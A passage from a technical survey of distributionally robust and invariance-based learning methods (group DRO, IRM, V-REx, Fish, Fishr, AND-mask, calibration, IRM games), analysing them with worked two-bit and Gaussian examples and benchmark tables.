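The earlier system, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, illustrates this. X1 and the label noise both have variance s, which is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The noise in X2 has variance 1 in both. The best regression for a mixture of the domains puts weight s̄ / (s̄ + 1) on X2, where s̄ is the average of s over the mixture.

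| Training | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|
| ERM, equal domains | 0.938 |
| Robust, all baselines zero | 0.952 |
| Robust, variance of Y as baseline | 0.909 |
| IRM | 0 |

Robust training with zero baselines relies on X2 even more than ERM does, because it fits only the noisier domain. Changing the baselines can move the weight on X2 between 0.909 and 0.952, but never to 0.

This result is acceptable if the test domain is similar to the training domains. For s between 10 and 20, the robust predictor with zero baselines has a squared error below 1, while the causal rule that predicts Y by X1 has an error of s. But at s = 0.1, the robust predictor's error is 0.91 and the causal rule's is 0.1. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this as the difference between interpolating among training domains and extrapolating beyond them.

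The proposition is a weaker objection to group DRO when a recorded attribute defines the groups. With the four label-colour groups, group DRO is still a form of reweighted ERM, but weighting these groups equally gives exactly the distribution on which ERM learns the digit rule.

The proposition also does not mean that a weighted average loss can replace group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that suitable weights exist if the loss is convex, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. If the loss is not convex, suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0. The robust solution can still be a stationary point of some weighted average, as the proposition requires, without being its minimum.

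Kim and colleagues (2026) build a different set U for domain adaptation, where unlabelled test inputs are available. They mix the source domains' probabilities of each label given the input, and let the inputs vary slightly around those observed in the target domain. This handles new input distributions better than mixing whole domains, but does not allow for reversed correlations. In the two-bit example, when both bits are positive, the probability of a positive label is 96% in one training domain and 92% in the other, so every mixture gives between 92% and 96%, while the test domain has 25%.

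### Missing or inexact groups

Group DRO can still help when the group labels are imperfect. In another experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which together with hair colour made 64 groups. Group DRO with strong weight decay reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick presumably worked fairly well because it is closely related to gender in these photographs.

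Leaving out a group altogether could be more harmful. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group such that, when it is omitted, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. With two groups, this follows because ERM minimizes a weighted average of both losses, so any model with a lower loss on one group must have a higher loss on the other.

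The word "some" makes this a weak result, as the two-bit example shows. If the omitted group has positive labels and a negative colour bit, the digit rule is still optimal for the other three groups, with a worst loss of 0.375, and it has the same loss on the omitted group. But a model that outputs half the digit bit when colour is positive and −1 when colour is negative has the same worst loss on the three known groups. Its loss on the omitted group is 2, compared with 1.087 for ERM. The group DRO objective does not favour either solution.

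Experiments in the same paper suggest that partial knowledge of the groups is often useful. They used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The methods were given only one attribute, such as race, but were tested on additional groups, such as combinations of race and gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The middle column shows a method that retrains the classifier with balanced classes and uses group labels only to choose settings.

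| Known attribute | ERM | Balanced classes | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, race | 41.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| CivilComments, Black | 48.0 | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| CivilComments, LGBTQ | 48.0 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| CivilComments, Muslim | 48.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

Group DRO did much better than ERM in all five cases, so the harm the theorem allows did not occur here. But balancing the classes helped about as much in four of the five. Much of group DRO's gain may therefore come from giving more weight to a rare label rather than from using labels for race, gender or identity. The results are also noisy, with a standard deviation of more than 7 points for group DRO on CheXpert.

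### Changes within a group

Group DRO assumes that the examples in each group have the same distribution in training and at test. This is doubtful for small groups, since a sample as small as the 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not be typical. The assumption could also fail for every group if a new camera changed the images.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge U to cover such changes. Their set still contains every mixture of groups, but each group's distribution may now move as well. In effect, the features of an example, taken from just before the network's last layer, can shift by a distance of up to

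ε / √n_g,

while its label stays the same. Smaller groups get more room, so the allowed distance for a group of 56 images is about eight times that for a group of 3,600. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary group DRO. To test the method, they changed which images of the minority groups went into the training and test sets. Existing robust methods failed consistently under these conditions, while theirs remained accurate.

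Training on this objective requires finding the most harmful shift for each example, which Jo and colleagues approximate with a single gradient step. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) consider this approximation poor and replace it with a formula that needs no search. They also learn an allowed distance for each group instead of tuning ε by trial and error.

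Another setting that they learn is η in a softened version of group DRO, which chooses the group weights q to maximize

Σ over groups g of q_g × (loss of group g) − (η/2) × ‖q − (1/m, …, 1/m)‖².

At η = 0 this is group DRO, and for very large η all groups get equal weight. The usual way to choose η is to train one model per candidate value and compare the models' worst-group losses on validation data. Shen and colleagues instead adjust η, the allowed distances and the representation by gradient steps on the validation loss, while fitting the last layer to the training data. They prove guarantees comparable to those for an exhaustive search. The method still needs validation data with group labels, including enough examples from the smallest group.

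### Small validation sets and noisy groups

That last requirement is hard to meet when data are scarce. If the validation set contains 20 examples of the smallest group, a single example changes the measured accuracy on that group by five percentage points. This problem doesn't arise in Waterbirds, because its creators could place as many birds as they liked on the rarer background. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as unbalanced as the training set.

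Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this harder case with little data, very small minority groups and validation sets that had the same spurious correlation as the training sets. Model selection became unreliable, and an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other standard method in the comparison. The most consistent of them adds altered copies of training images to break the spurious correlation. However, the study applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the spurious attribute, whereas the original method uses group DRO from the start of training.

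Noise within a group also causes problems. If many labels in one group are wrong, its loss stays high whatever the model does, and the algorithm keeps increasing its weight. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that robust optimization in general is sensitive to outliers, and cites DORO, a method that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. When the groups are unknown, this risks discarding the minority group, whose examples may be the ones with the highest loss.

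### Newer uses

Some recent work keeps the worst-group objective but changes what a group is. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), each group consists of patients who had the same combination of medical tests, so the inputs differ between groups. How often each combination occurs depends on what doctors order, which may change. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, treat the data on each of several connected computers as a group. They prove guarantees for the model on each computer, whereas earlier work covered only an average of the models, which no single computer has.

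Developers of language models use group DRO to decide what to train on. DoReMi runs it on a small model to choose how much of each kind of text to use when training a larger one. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematical problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and update the groups as it improves. They give more weight to problems in groups with a high loss. Compared with equal weighting, this led to a relative increase of 9% to 13% in the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These groups reflect difficulty rather than a spurious attribute, so the gains do not show whether the models rely less on unreliable features.

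## Other penalties for invariance, from 2020

IRMv1 penalizes a model if rescaling its output would lower the risk in some training domain. Since 2020, researchers have proposed many alternatives, most of the form

Σ over training domains d of R(f, d) + λ × (penalty for differences between domains).

These penalties differ in what they require to be the same in every domain: the risk, its gradient, the spread of the gradients, or the average label for each output.

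### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, try to make the risks themselves equal. Their main method, V-REx, uses the variance of the risks as the penalty:

Σ over d of R(f, d) + λ × Var(R(f, 1), …, R(f, m)),

where m is the number of training domains. A model that relies on colour has a lower risk where colour is more reliable, so the penalty discourages using colour. It may do this by making the model worse in its best domain.

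The two-bit example shows how much depends on λ. Suppose there are only two candidate rules and the risk is the error rate.

| Rule | Error at β = 0.1 | Error at β = 0.2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 10% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Follow the digit | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

Adding the penalty to the mean error gives 0.15 + 0.0025λ for colour and 0.25 for the digit, so the digit has the lower total only if λ is above 40. (The formula uses the sum of the errors, which makes the threshold 80.) If colour were wrong 14% and 16% of the time instead, λ would have to exceed 1,000. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) changes the penalty slightly to give it a theoretical basis and a scheme for choosing λ.

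With a large enough λ, V-REx also works when the predictor can mix the bits. For a predictor a × digit + b × colour, half the squared error differs between the two training domains by 0.1 × b × (2 − a). The difference is zero only if b = 0 or a = 2, and a = 2 gives a loss of at least 1.5. With b = 0, the best predictor is half the digit bit, which has a loss of 0.375.

V-REx can succeed where IRMv1 fails. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the digit is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty relies on colour even more than ERM does. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.30 for ERM and 0.18 for V-REx.

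The word "extrapolation" comes from a related method, MM-REx, which extends group DRO, with domains as groups, by allowing negative weights on the training domains, down to some limit, as long as the weights add up to 1. In the two-bit example, weights of −3 and 4 on the two training domains give β = 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, where colour carries no information. A limit of −3 or lower therefore makes half the digit bit the optimal predictor. Some combinations, such as weights of 4 and −3, which give β = −0.2, are not real distributions. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable than MM-REx.

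V-REx also reacts to changes in the inputs alone. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the frequency of classes, digits or shades also differs between the training domains, and V-REx did significantly better than IRM in all of them. But both methods were hard to tune. In a random search under strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat it with only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings in the three variants.

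### Gradients that agree

Other methods compare the gradients G_d of each domain's risk with respect to the model's parameters. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a multiple of the average inner product G_i · G_j from the training loss. If the inner product is positive, a small gradient descent step on one domain's risk also reduces the other's.

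Optimizing this directly requires second derivatives, so they use an approximation called Fish:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Update the copy with one small gradient step per domain, taking the domains in random order.
3. Move the original model part of the way towards the copy.

After a step of size α on domain 1, the gradient for domain 2 is approximately G_2 − αH_2G_1, where H_2 is the matrix of second derivatives of domain 2's loss. Averaged over both orders of the domains, the correction term is −α/2 times the gradient of G_1 · G_2. Training moves against the gradient, so the correction from taking the steps in sequence increases the inner product.

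On a small dataset with one invariant and two useful spurious features, a linear model trained by ERM had 97% accuracy in training and 57% at test. Training with Fish gave 93% in both. In the two-bit example, the two gradients at the ERM predictor sum to zero, so they are exact opposites and Fish penalizes that predictor.

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, instead look at the sign of each gradient component. Their example is a pair of second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has arrows showing the solutions, and the other has handwritten answers. Someone who studies both books could learn to follow arrows and read handwriting without learning chess. To prevent such patchwork solutions, their AND-mask updates a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in enough domains. The condition for parameter j is

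|Σ over d of sign(G_d,j)| ≥ τ × (number of domains),

where τ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise the parameter stays unchanged in that step.

This rule suits shortcuts that exist in only one domain, but colour in the two-bit example predicts the label in the same direction in both training domains. When the weights start at zero, both domains' gradients therefore increase the weight on colour. If the steps are small and the rule requires full agreement, training stops with weights of about 0.30 on the digit and 0.51 on colour, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 for ERM. The output still has the sign of the colour bit, and the test loss is 0.87, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

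Training with the AND-mask can also get stuck in "dead zones" where the gradient signs disagree. *SAND-mask* (2021) reduces this problem by weighting each component by how well the gradients agree in size and sign.

### The spread of the gradients

Average gradients hide how much the gradients of single examples differ. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute the variance of these gradients for each parameter. If v_d is the list of variances in domain d and v̄ its average over domains, the penalty is

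the average over d of ‖v_d − v̄‖².

For a classifier with one output p between 0 and 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the final bias is p − y, where y is the label. Fishr's penalty uses the variance of the gradients, but replacing the variance with the average square made little difference in experiments. With that replacement, the bias part of the penalty is V-REx with mean squared error as the loss. For the weight on feature z_k, the gradient is (p − y) × z_k, so the squared error is weighted by z_k². Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. In the two-bit example, this weighting has no effect for a classifier on the raw bits, because every feature is +1 or −1 and its square is always 1.

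Ramé and colleagues also connect the penalty to the shape of the loss. In their Colored MNIST experiment, gradient variances closely track the second derivatives of the loss, so equal variances mean that the loss has a similar height and curvature in every domain. In most of their experiments, they apply the penalty only to the last layer. This adds 2.7% to the training time on one dataset with seven classes, whereas Fish multiplies training time by roughly the number of domains.

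### Calibration across domains

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are positive. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose requiring calibration in every training domain, either during training or by adjusting an existing model. They prove that under certain conditions a model calibrated in every training domain is free of spurious correlations.

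In the two-bit example, a model that uses only colour might give a probability of 85% when the colour bit is positive. This is correct for the pooled data but not for either domain, where the correct values are 90% and 80%. A model that uses only the digit can give 75%, which is correct in both domains.

Calibration is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty, which checks only one number per domain. In the variant where IRMv1 relies on colour, its predictor outputs 0.96 when both bits are positive, while the average label is 0.95 in one training domain and 0.93 in the other. The errors for different outputs cancel, so the predictor satisfies the IRMv1 penalty even though it is not calibrated. However, detecting such small differences takes a lot of data.

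### Games between domains

Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, return to the original two-level problem. Each domain has its own classifier, but every prediction uses the average of all the classifiers. Training adjusts each classifier to lower the risk on its own domain while the others stay fixed. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower its domain's risk. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that this approach removes IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers.

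Suppose the representation keeps only the digit bit. The best average weight on it is 0.5 in both domains, so any two weights that sum to 1 are an equilibrium. If the representation keeps only colour, the best average is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other. The first domain's weight keeps rising and the second's keeps falling, so there is no equilibrium. Limiting the weights can create one. If they must lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium weights are 1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.6, so the predictor still relies on colour.

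### Noisy labels and noise-free labels

Equal risks are the wrong demand if some domains are harder than others. In the system where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, a predictor with weight v1 on X1 and v2 on X2 has a squared error of

(v1 + v2 − 1)² × Var(X1) + (1 − v2)² × Var(noise in Y) + v2² × Var(noise in X2).

If only the noise in X2 differs between domains, the risks are equal only when v2 = 0, and minimizing the error then gives the causal rule, v1 = 1. If only the noise in Y differs, the risks are equal only when v2 = 1, and the best v1 is then 0, so V-REx predicts the label entirely from its effect, X2.

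Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on the linear systems that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to test IRM. When label noise differed between domains and all variables were observed, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the effects of Y was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y from each domain's risk did not fix V-REx's high error, and it made results worse when label noise was the same in every domain.

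The table below shows which other criteria the causal rule satisfies. The noise in Y has variance 10 in domain A and 20 in domain B, and X1 has variance 10 in both. The representation keeps only X1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| What must be equal | Value in A | Value in B | Causal rule accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (V-REx) | 5 | 10 | no |
| Gradient variance (Fishr) | 100 | 200 | no |
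| Average gradient in the last layer | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Average label when the output is x (IRM, calibration) | x | x | yes |

The rule also satisfies the IRM games criterion, since the same classifier is best in both domains. But this advantage depends on noise that leaves the average label unchanged, which is natural in regression but not when labels are flipped. If the digit bit is wrong 20% of the time in one domain and 30% in the other, the average label for a positive digit bit is 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. A rule based on the digit then satisfies none of the criteria in the table. If colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, V-REx would not choose the digit rule at any λ, because the error rates for colour have the same variance and a lower mean. For λ above 140, random guessing would have a lower V-REx objective than either rule.

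IRM has a different problem when the labels have no noise. Suppose the digit bit always equals the label. The predictor digit + 0.5 × colour then always has the correct sign, and its output determines the label in every training domain, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. But if a new domain had more intense colours, with values of ±3 instead of ±1, a positive digit bit with a negative colour would give an output of −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

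*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case by also minimizing the representation's entropy, a measure of the information it contains. In the example, the digit alone has an entropy of 1 bit, while digit + 0.5 × colour has 1.47 bits in one training domain and 1.72 in the other, so the entropy penalty removes colour. The proof is for linear models and requires the training domains to cover the invariant features that occur at test time. The penalty cannot replace IRM's constraint when labels are noisy, because colour alone also has an entropy of 1 bit.

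Ramé and colleagues tested several penalties on Colored MNIST with and without the 25% label noise. They ran all methods with the settings originally tuned for IRM. The table shows percent accuracy in the test domain, where the colours are reversed.

| Method | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.0 | 91.8 |
| IRM | 65.6 | 82.2 |
| V-REx | 67.2 | 95.3 |
| Fishr, all layers | 71.2 | 93.6 |
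| Fishr, last layer | 69.5 | 95.3 |

Without label noise, IRM did worse than ERM, as the theory suggests it might. V-REx and Fishr did well with and without label noise, but the amount of noise here was the same in every domain.

### Recent variants

Jin and colleagues considered noise in the inputs, such as snow that partly hides a dog. They added random noise to both bits, with a different mean and variance in each training domain. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 and V-REx learn to output 0, which has a loss of 0.5. A smaller λ would not help V-REx, because the noise adds more loss in the domain where colour is more reliable, which offsets part of colour's advantage there. The ERM predictor's risk differs by only 0.002 between domains, compared with 0.006 for the best digit rule.

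Their method, ICorr, penalizes differences between domains in

E[(f(X) − average output) × Y].

Independent noise does not affect this quantity, and ICorr reaches a loss of 0.1805 in the same example, close to the optimal 0.18. ICorr also accepts the causal rule in the table of criteria above. However, the quantity depends on how much the invariant feature varies. In the earlier case where the digit bit is positive 50% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, a predictor equal to half the digit bit gives values of 0.25 and 0.16. ICorr would penalize this predictor, while IRM and V-REx would not.

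*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that a low training loss by itself makes the IRMv1 penalty small, even if the model uses spurious features. Its method applies the idea behind MM-REx to the penalty instead of the risk. This requires a penalty that is linear in the data distribution, so the method squares each example's derivative before averaging. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and four image datasets, the method had better accuracy and calibration than earlier IRM variants.

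The change causes a problem when labels are noisy. In the two-bit example, the invariant predictor outputs half the digit bit. Its derivatives for single examples average to zero, but their squares do not, so its penalty is positive in every domain. A predictor that always outputs 0 has no penalty, so training with too large a λ would favour it.

Some work interprets IRM's penalty as a form of total variation, which measures how much the risk changes as the classifier changes. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Total Variation Invariant Risk Minimization*, combine such a penalty with extra weight on rare or hard examples within each domain. This reweighting is closer to robust optimization than to a new definition of invariance. If there are no domain labels, their method infers the domains. They report consistent improvements in average and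 worst-domain performance on regression, tabular, time-series and image data.

### How different the penalties are

Some of the methods are nearly the same. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, take a gradient step on one domain and then minimize the resulting loss on another. For a small step α, this loss is approximately

R(f, j) − α × G_i · G_j,

which is the objective behind Fish. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) makes the same point about an older method called MLDG. Bae and colleagues add the standard deviation of the losses, with a small weight. Using a standard deviation instead of a variance makes a practical difference. In the comparison of error rates in the two-bit example, it lowers the λ needed to exclude colour from 40 to 2.

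Implementation details can also matter more than the choice of penalty. Ramé and colleagues ran V-REx and Fishr in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, which trains on small batches. On Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out, Fishr reached 58.9% accuracy when it averaged the gradient variances over many batches and 34.0% when it didn't. V-REx reached 59.9% with the same kind of averaging. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, Fishr led V-REx by about two points with or without the averaging.

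The next table gives accuracy in percent from the same paper. "Test" means the settings were chosen with validation data from the test domain, and "training" means they were chosen with data from the training domains only. The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three domains, each held out in turn.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test | Colored MNIST, training | Seven datasets, test | Seven datasets, training |
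|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 52.0 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 51.3 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 51.6 | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 52.0 | 70.8 | 67.1 |

When settings are chosen using the test domain, the methods differ widely on Colored MNIST, consistent with the two-bit example. The AND-mask hardly improves on ERM, while IRM, V-REx and Fishr beat ERM by about ten points. This dataset accounts for most of Fishr's lead in the seven-dataset average. Without it, Fishr averages 71.1%, compared with 71.0% for CORAL, which matches feature distributions, and 70.5% for ERM. When settings are chosen using only the training domains, all six methods score between 51.3% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST.

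## How many domains are needed, and how different, 2020–2026

Poor tuning explains only some of the failures of IRM and its variants. Even with perfect optimization and unlimited data from every domain, these methods can learn a spurious attribute if the training domains are too few or too similar. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many domains linear IRM needs in a simple Gaussian model.

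### A Gaussian model of spurious features

The model generates each example in three steps:

1. Draw the label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. Draw the invariant features from a Gaussian with mean y × μ_c and variance σ_c², and the spurious features from a Gaussian with mean y × μ_e and variance σ_e².
3. Combine all the features into an input x, in such a way that different features never give the same input.

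Only μ_e and σ_e vary between domains. Let E be the number of training domains and d_e the number of spurious features, which the paper calls environmental features. If the inputs are linear mixtures of the features and the representation is also linear, the outcome depends on which number is larger:

- If E > d_e, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and allows useful predictions ignores the spurious features, under mild conditions on how the domains differ.
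- If E ≤ d_e and the mean vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that includes spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower risk than the best predictor based on invariant features alone, so IRM prefers it.

The argument comes down to counting equations. Take a weighted sum of the spurious features, with a weight vector p of length 1. In each domain, its mean is p · μ_e for positive labels and the opposite for negative ones, and its variance is σ_e². The best logistic classifier multiplies it by 2(p · μ_e) / σ_e². This multiplier is the same in every domain if

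p · μ_e = t × σ_e² for every training domain,

where t is any fixed number. Dividing by t leaves E linear equations with d_e unknowns. They have a solution if there are at most d_e domains with linearly independent means, but usually not if there is one more domain.

Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 1, and two spurious features with means (2, 1) in the first domain and (1, 2) in the second. All variances are 1, and both labels are equally common. Neither spurious feature is equally reliable in both domains, but their sum has mean 3 in both, so IRM keeps the sum.

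| Features used | Error in both training domains | Error in a domain with means (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both (IRM) | 1.0% | 93% |

ERM with a linear model learns the same predictor as IRM here, because the two spurious features are interchangeable in the pooled data. The middle row illustrates another result by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only them can satisfy the constraint and still have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

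A third domain with means (1, 1) would solve the problem, because the sum would have mean 2 there, but one with means (3, 0) would not, because the sum would still have mean 3. Whether a set of domains is sufficient therefore depends on their means as well as their number.

This threshold is slightly lower than the one in the original theorem for linear IRM. With ten invariant and ten spurious features, it is 11 domains instead of 13. The original theorem also did not settle the case of fewer domains. The two-bit example has one spurious bit and two domains, which is enough for IRM, although bits are not Gaussian. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have far more spurious features than there are domains. They extend their results to V-REx and similar methods.

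### Nonlinear models can hide the failure

With nonlinear models, no comparable number of domains is known to be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. They place a ball around each of the two class means, μ_e and −μ_e, of every training domain in the space of spurious features. If an example falls inside one of the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, it uses all the features, weighted as in ERM.

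With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14.1, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. On the few examples outside, the predictor has the same lower risk as ERM. The number of examples needed to tell it apart from the truly invariant predictor grows exponentially with the number of spurious features.

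An ordinary new domain can reveal the difference. If each coordinate of μ_e varies between domains with variance 2, the means of two domains are typically 20 apart, so nearly all examples from a new domain fall outside the balls. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough in that domain, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of the examples.

This proves that a bad solution exists, but gradient descent may never find it. Even so, the training data hardly constrain what a network does outside the balls, so a low penalty is no reason to trust the network there. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also needs domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize where each one lies. The construction is therefore impossible in the two-bit example, where every domain contains the same four inputs.

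### A predictor that passes the wrong test

IRMv1 can fail on two bits for a different reason, because its penalty checks only whether multiplying the whole output by some number would lower the risk. Kamath and colleagues constructed a variant of the two-bit example in which the digit bit is wrong 10% of the time, while the colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. The penalty's limitation explains why IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does in this variant.

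Let u be the predictor's output when both bits are positive, and v its output when the digit bit is positive and the colour bit is negative. Flipping both bits reverses the sign of the output. With squared error, no other multiplier is better if E[f²] = E[fY]. In a domain where colour is wrong with probability β, this means

(0.9 − 0.8β)u² + (0.1 + 0.8β)v² = (0.9 − β)u + (β − 0.1)v.

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two domains satisfies it for every β. If u = v, the solutions are 0 and 0.8, which are the two invariant predictors. But the pairs (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), for which u + v = 1.25, also satisfy the equation. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 chooses the first of these pairs because it has the lowest training loss of the four solutions.

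| Predictor | u | v | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM at test, but the outputs it lists give 0.30.)

The IRMv1 solution violates IRM's original constraint because the average label for a given output varies between domains. When the output is 0.294, the average label is 0.385 at β = 0.2, 0.5 at β = 0.25 and 0.976 at β = 0.9. When the output is 0.956, the average label falls to 0 in the test domain. In training, the predictor is overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they differ, so the two errors cancel in the IRMv1 penalty.

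More training domains of the same kind do not remove the bad solution, because that solution satisfies the equation for every β. They can only change which of the four solutions has the lowest training loss. IRMv1 yields the digit rule only if the average β in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. A stronger penalty doesn't help either, because it makes the predictor rely more on colour.

All three predictors in the table still have the same sign as the digit bit, so each is wrong on only 10% of the test examples. IRMv1 gets only the confidence of the predictions wrong. The extra solutions exist only if the digit bit is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, it is wrong 25% of the time, so the problem doesn't arise there.

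Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks on coloured digits, using 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task, but about the same loss on the new one, where it had been predicted to do worse. The gap became more visible with a network that processed digit and colour separately. They also report that the settings for IRM in the IRM paper were chosen using accuracy on the test domain, which gave IRM an advantage over ERM.

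Even the exact IRM constraint can lead to the wrong choice if there are several invariant features. In another of their examples, two features are each invariant across all domains, but no invariant predictor can use both. A predictor using the first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while one using the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between domains from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM chooses the second feature, and the loss can rise to 0.5 in a new domain. The difference is small, but it shows that identifying every invariant predictor is not enough to find the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

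### How much data, and what kind of shift

Noise rates measured from real samples differ slightly from the true ones, so an exact constraint is too strict. Kamath and colleagues changed the noise rates by at most half a percentage point in three training domains where the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 then learned to output 0. The penalty therefore has to allow small violations of the constraint, and should grow only as the amount of data does.

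In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed a version of IRM in which the average squared derivative can be as large as ε instead of zero. Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same correct predictor and need about the same amount of data, so there is no reason to prefer IRM.

The result is different if some features are effects of the label, or if a hidden variable influences both the label and a feature. ERM then stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear models, IRM comes within a distance of √ε of the correct weights with probability 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

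(16 L⁴ / ε²) × log(2H / δ),

where H is the number of candidate models and L bounds the derivative for a single example. Halving the distance means dividing ε by 4, which takes 16 times as much data.

This guarantee also requires domains that differ in enough directions. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in its causes and there are n inputs, the required number of domains grows as n^p. With 20 inputs, a linear relation needs roughly 20 domains and a quadratic one roughly 400. Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected an error in the proof for linear models in an earlier version of the paper, and the main findings did not change.

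One study compared ERM and IRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In one version, colour correlated with the digit only because of how images were selected, so the probability of each label given the image was the same in every domain. ERM and IRM did about equally well there, while IRM did better in the other three. But when colour depended on whether the label had been flipped, rather than on the label itself, IRM's test error was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

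The domains must also share enough inputs, because IRM's constraint applies only to feature values that the domains have in common. Kamath and colleagues credit Ahuja and colleagues with arguing that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the domains overlap substantially. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues describe the related problem that IRM can deteriorate sharply when the domain strongly influences both the label and the spurious features. They add a penalty that matches feature distributions within each class, and report that it helps on modified versions of Colored MNIST.

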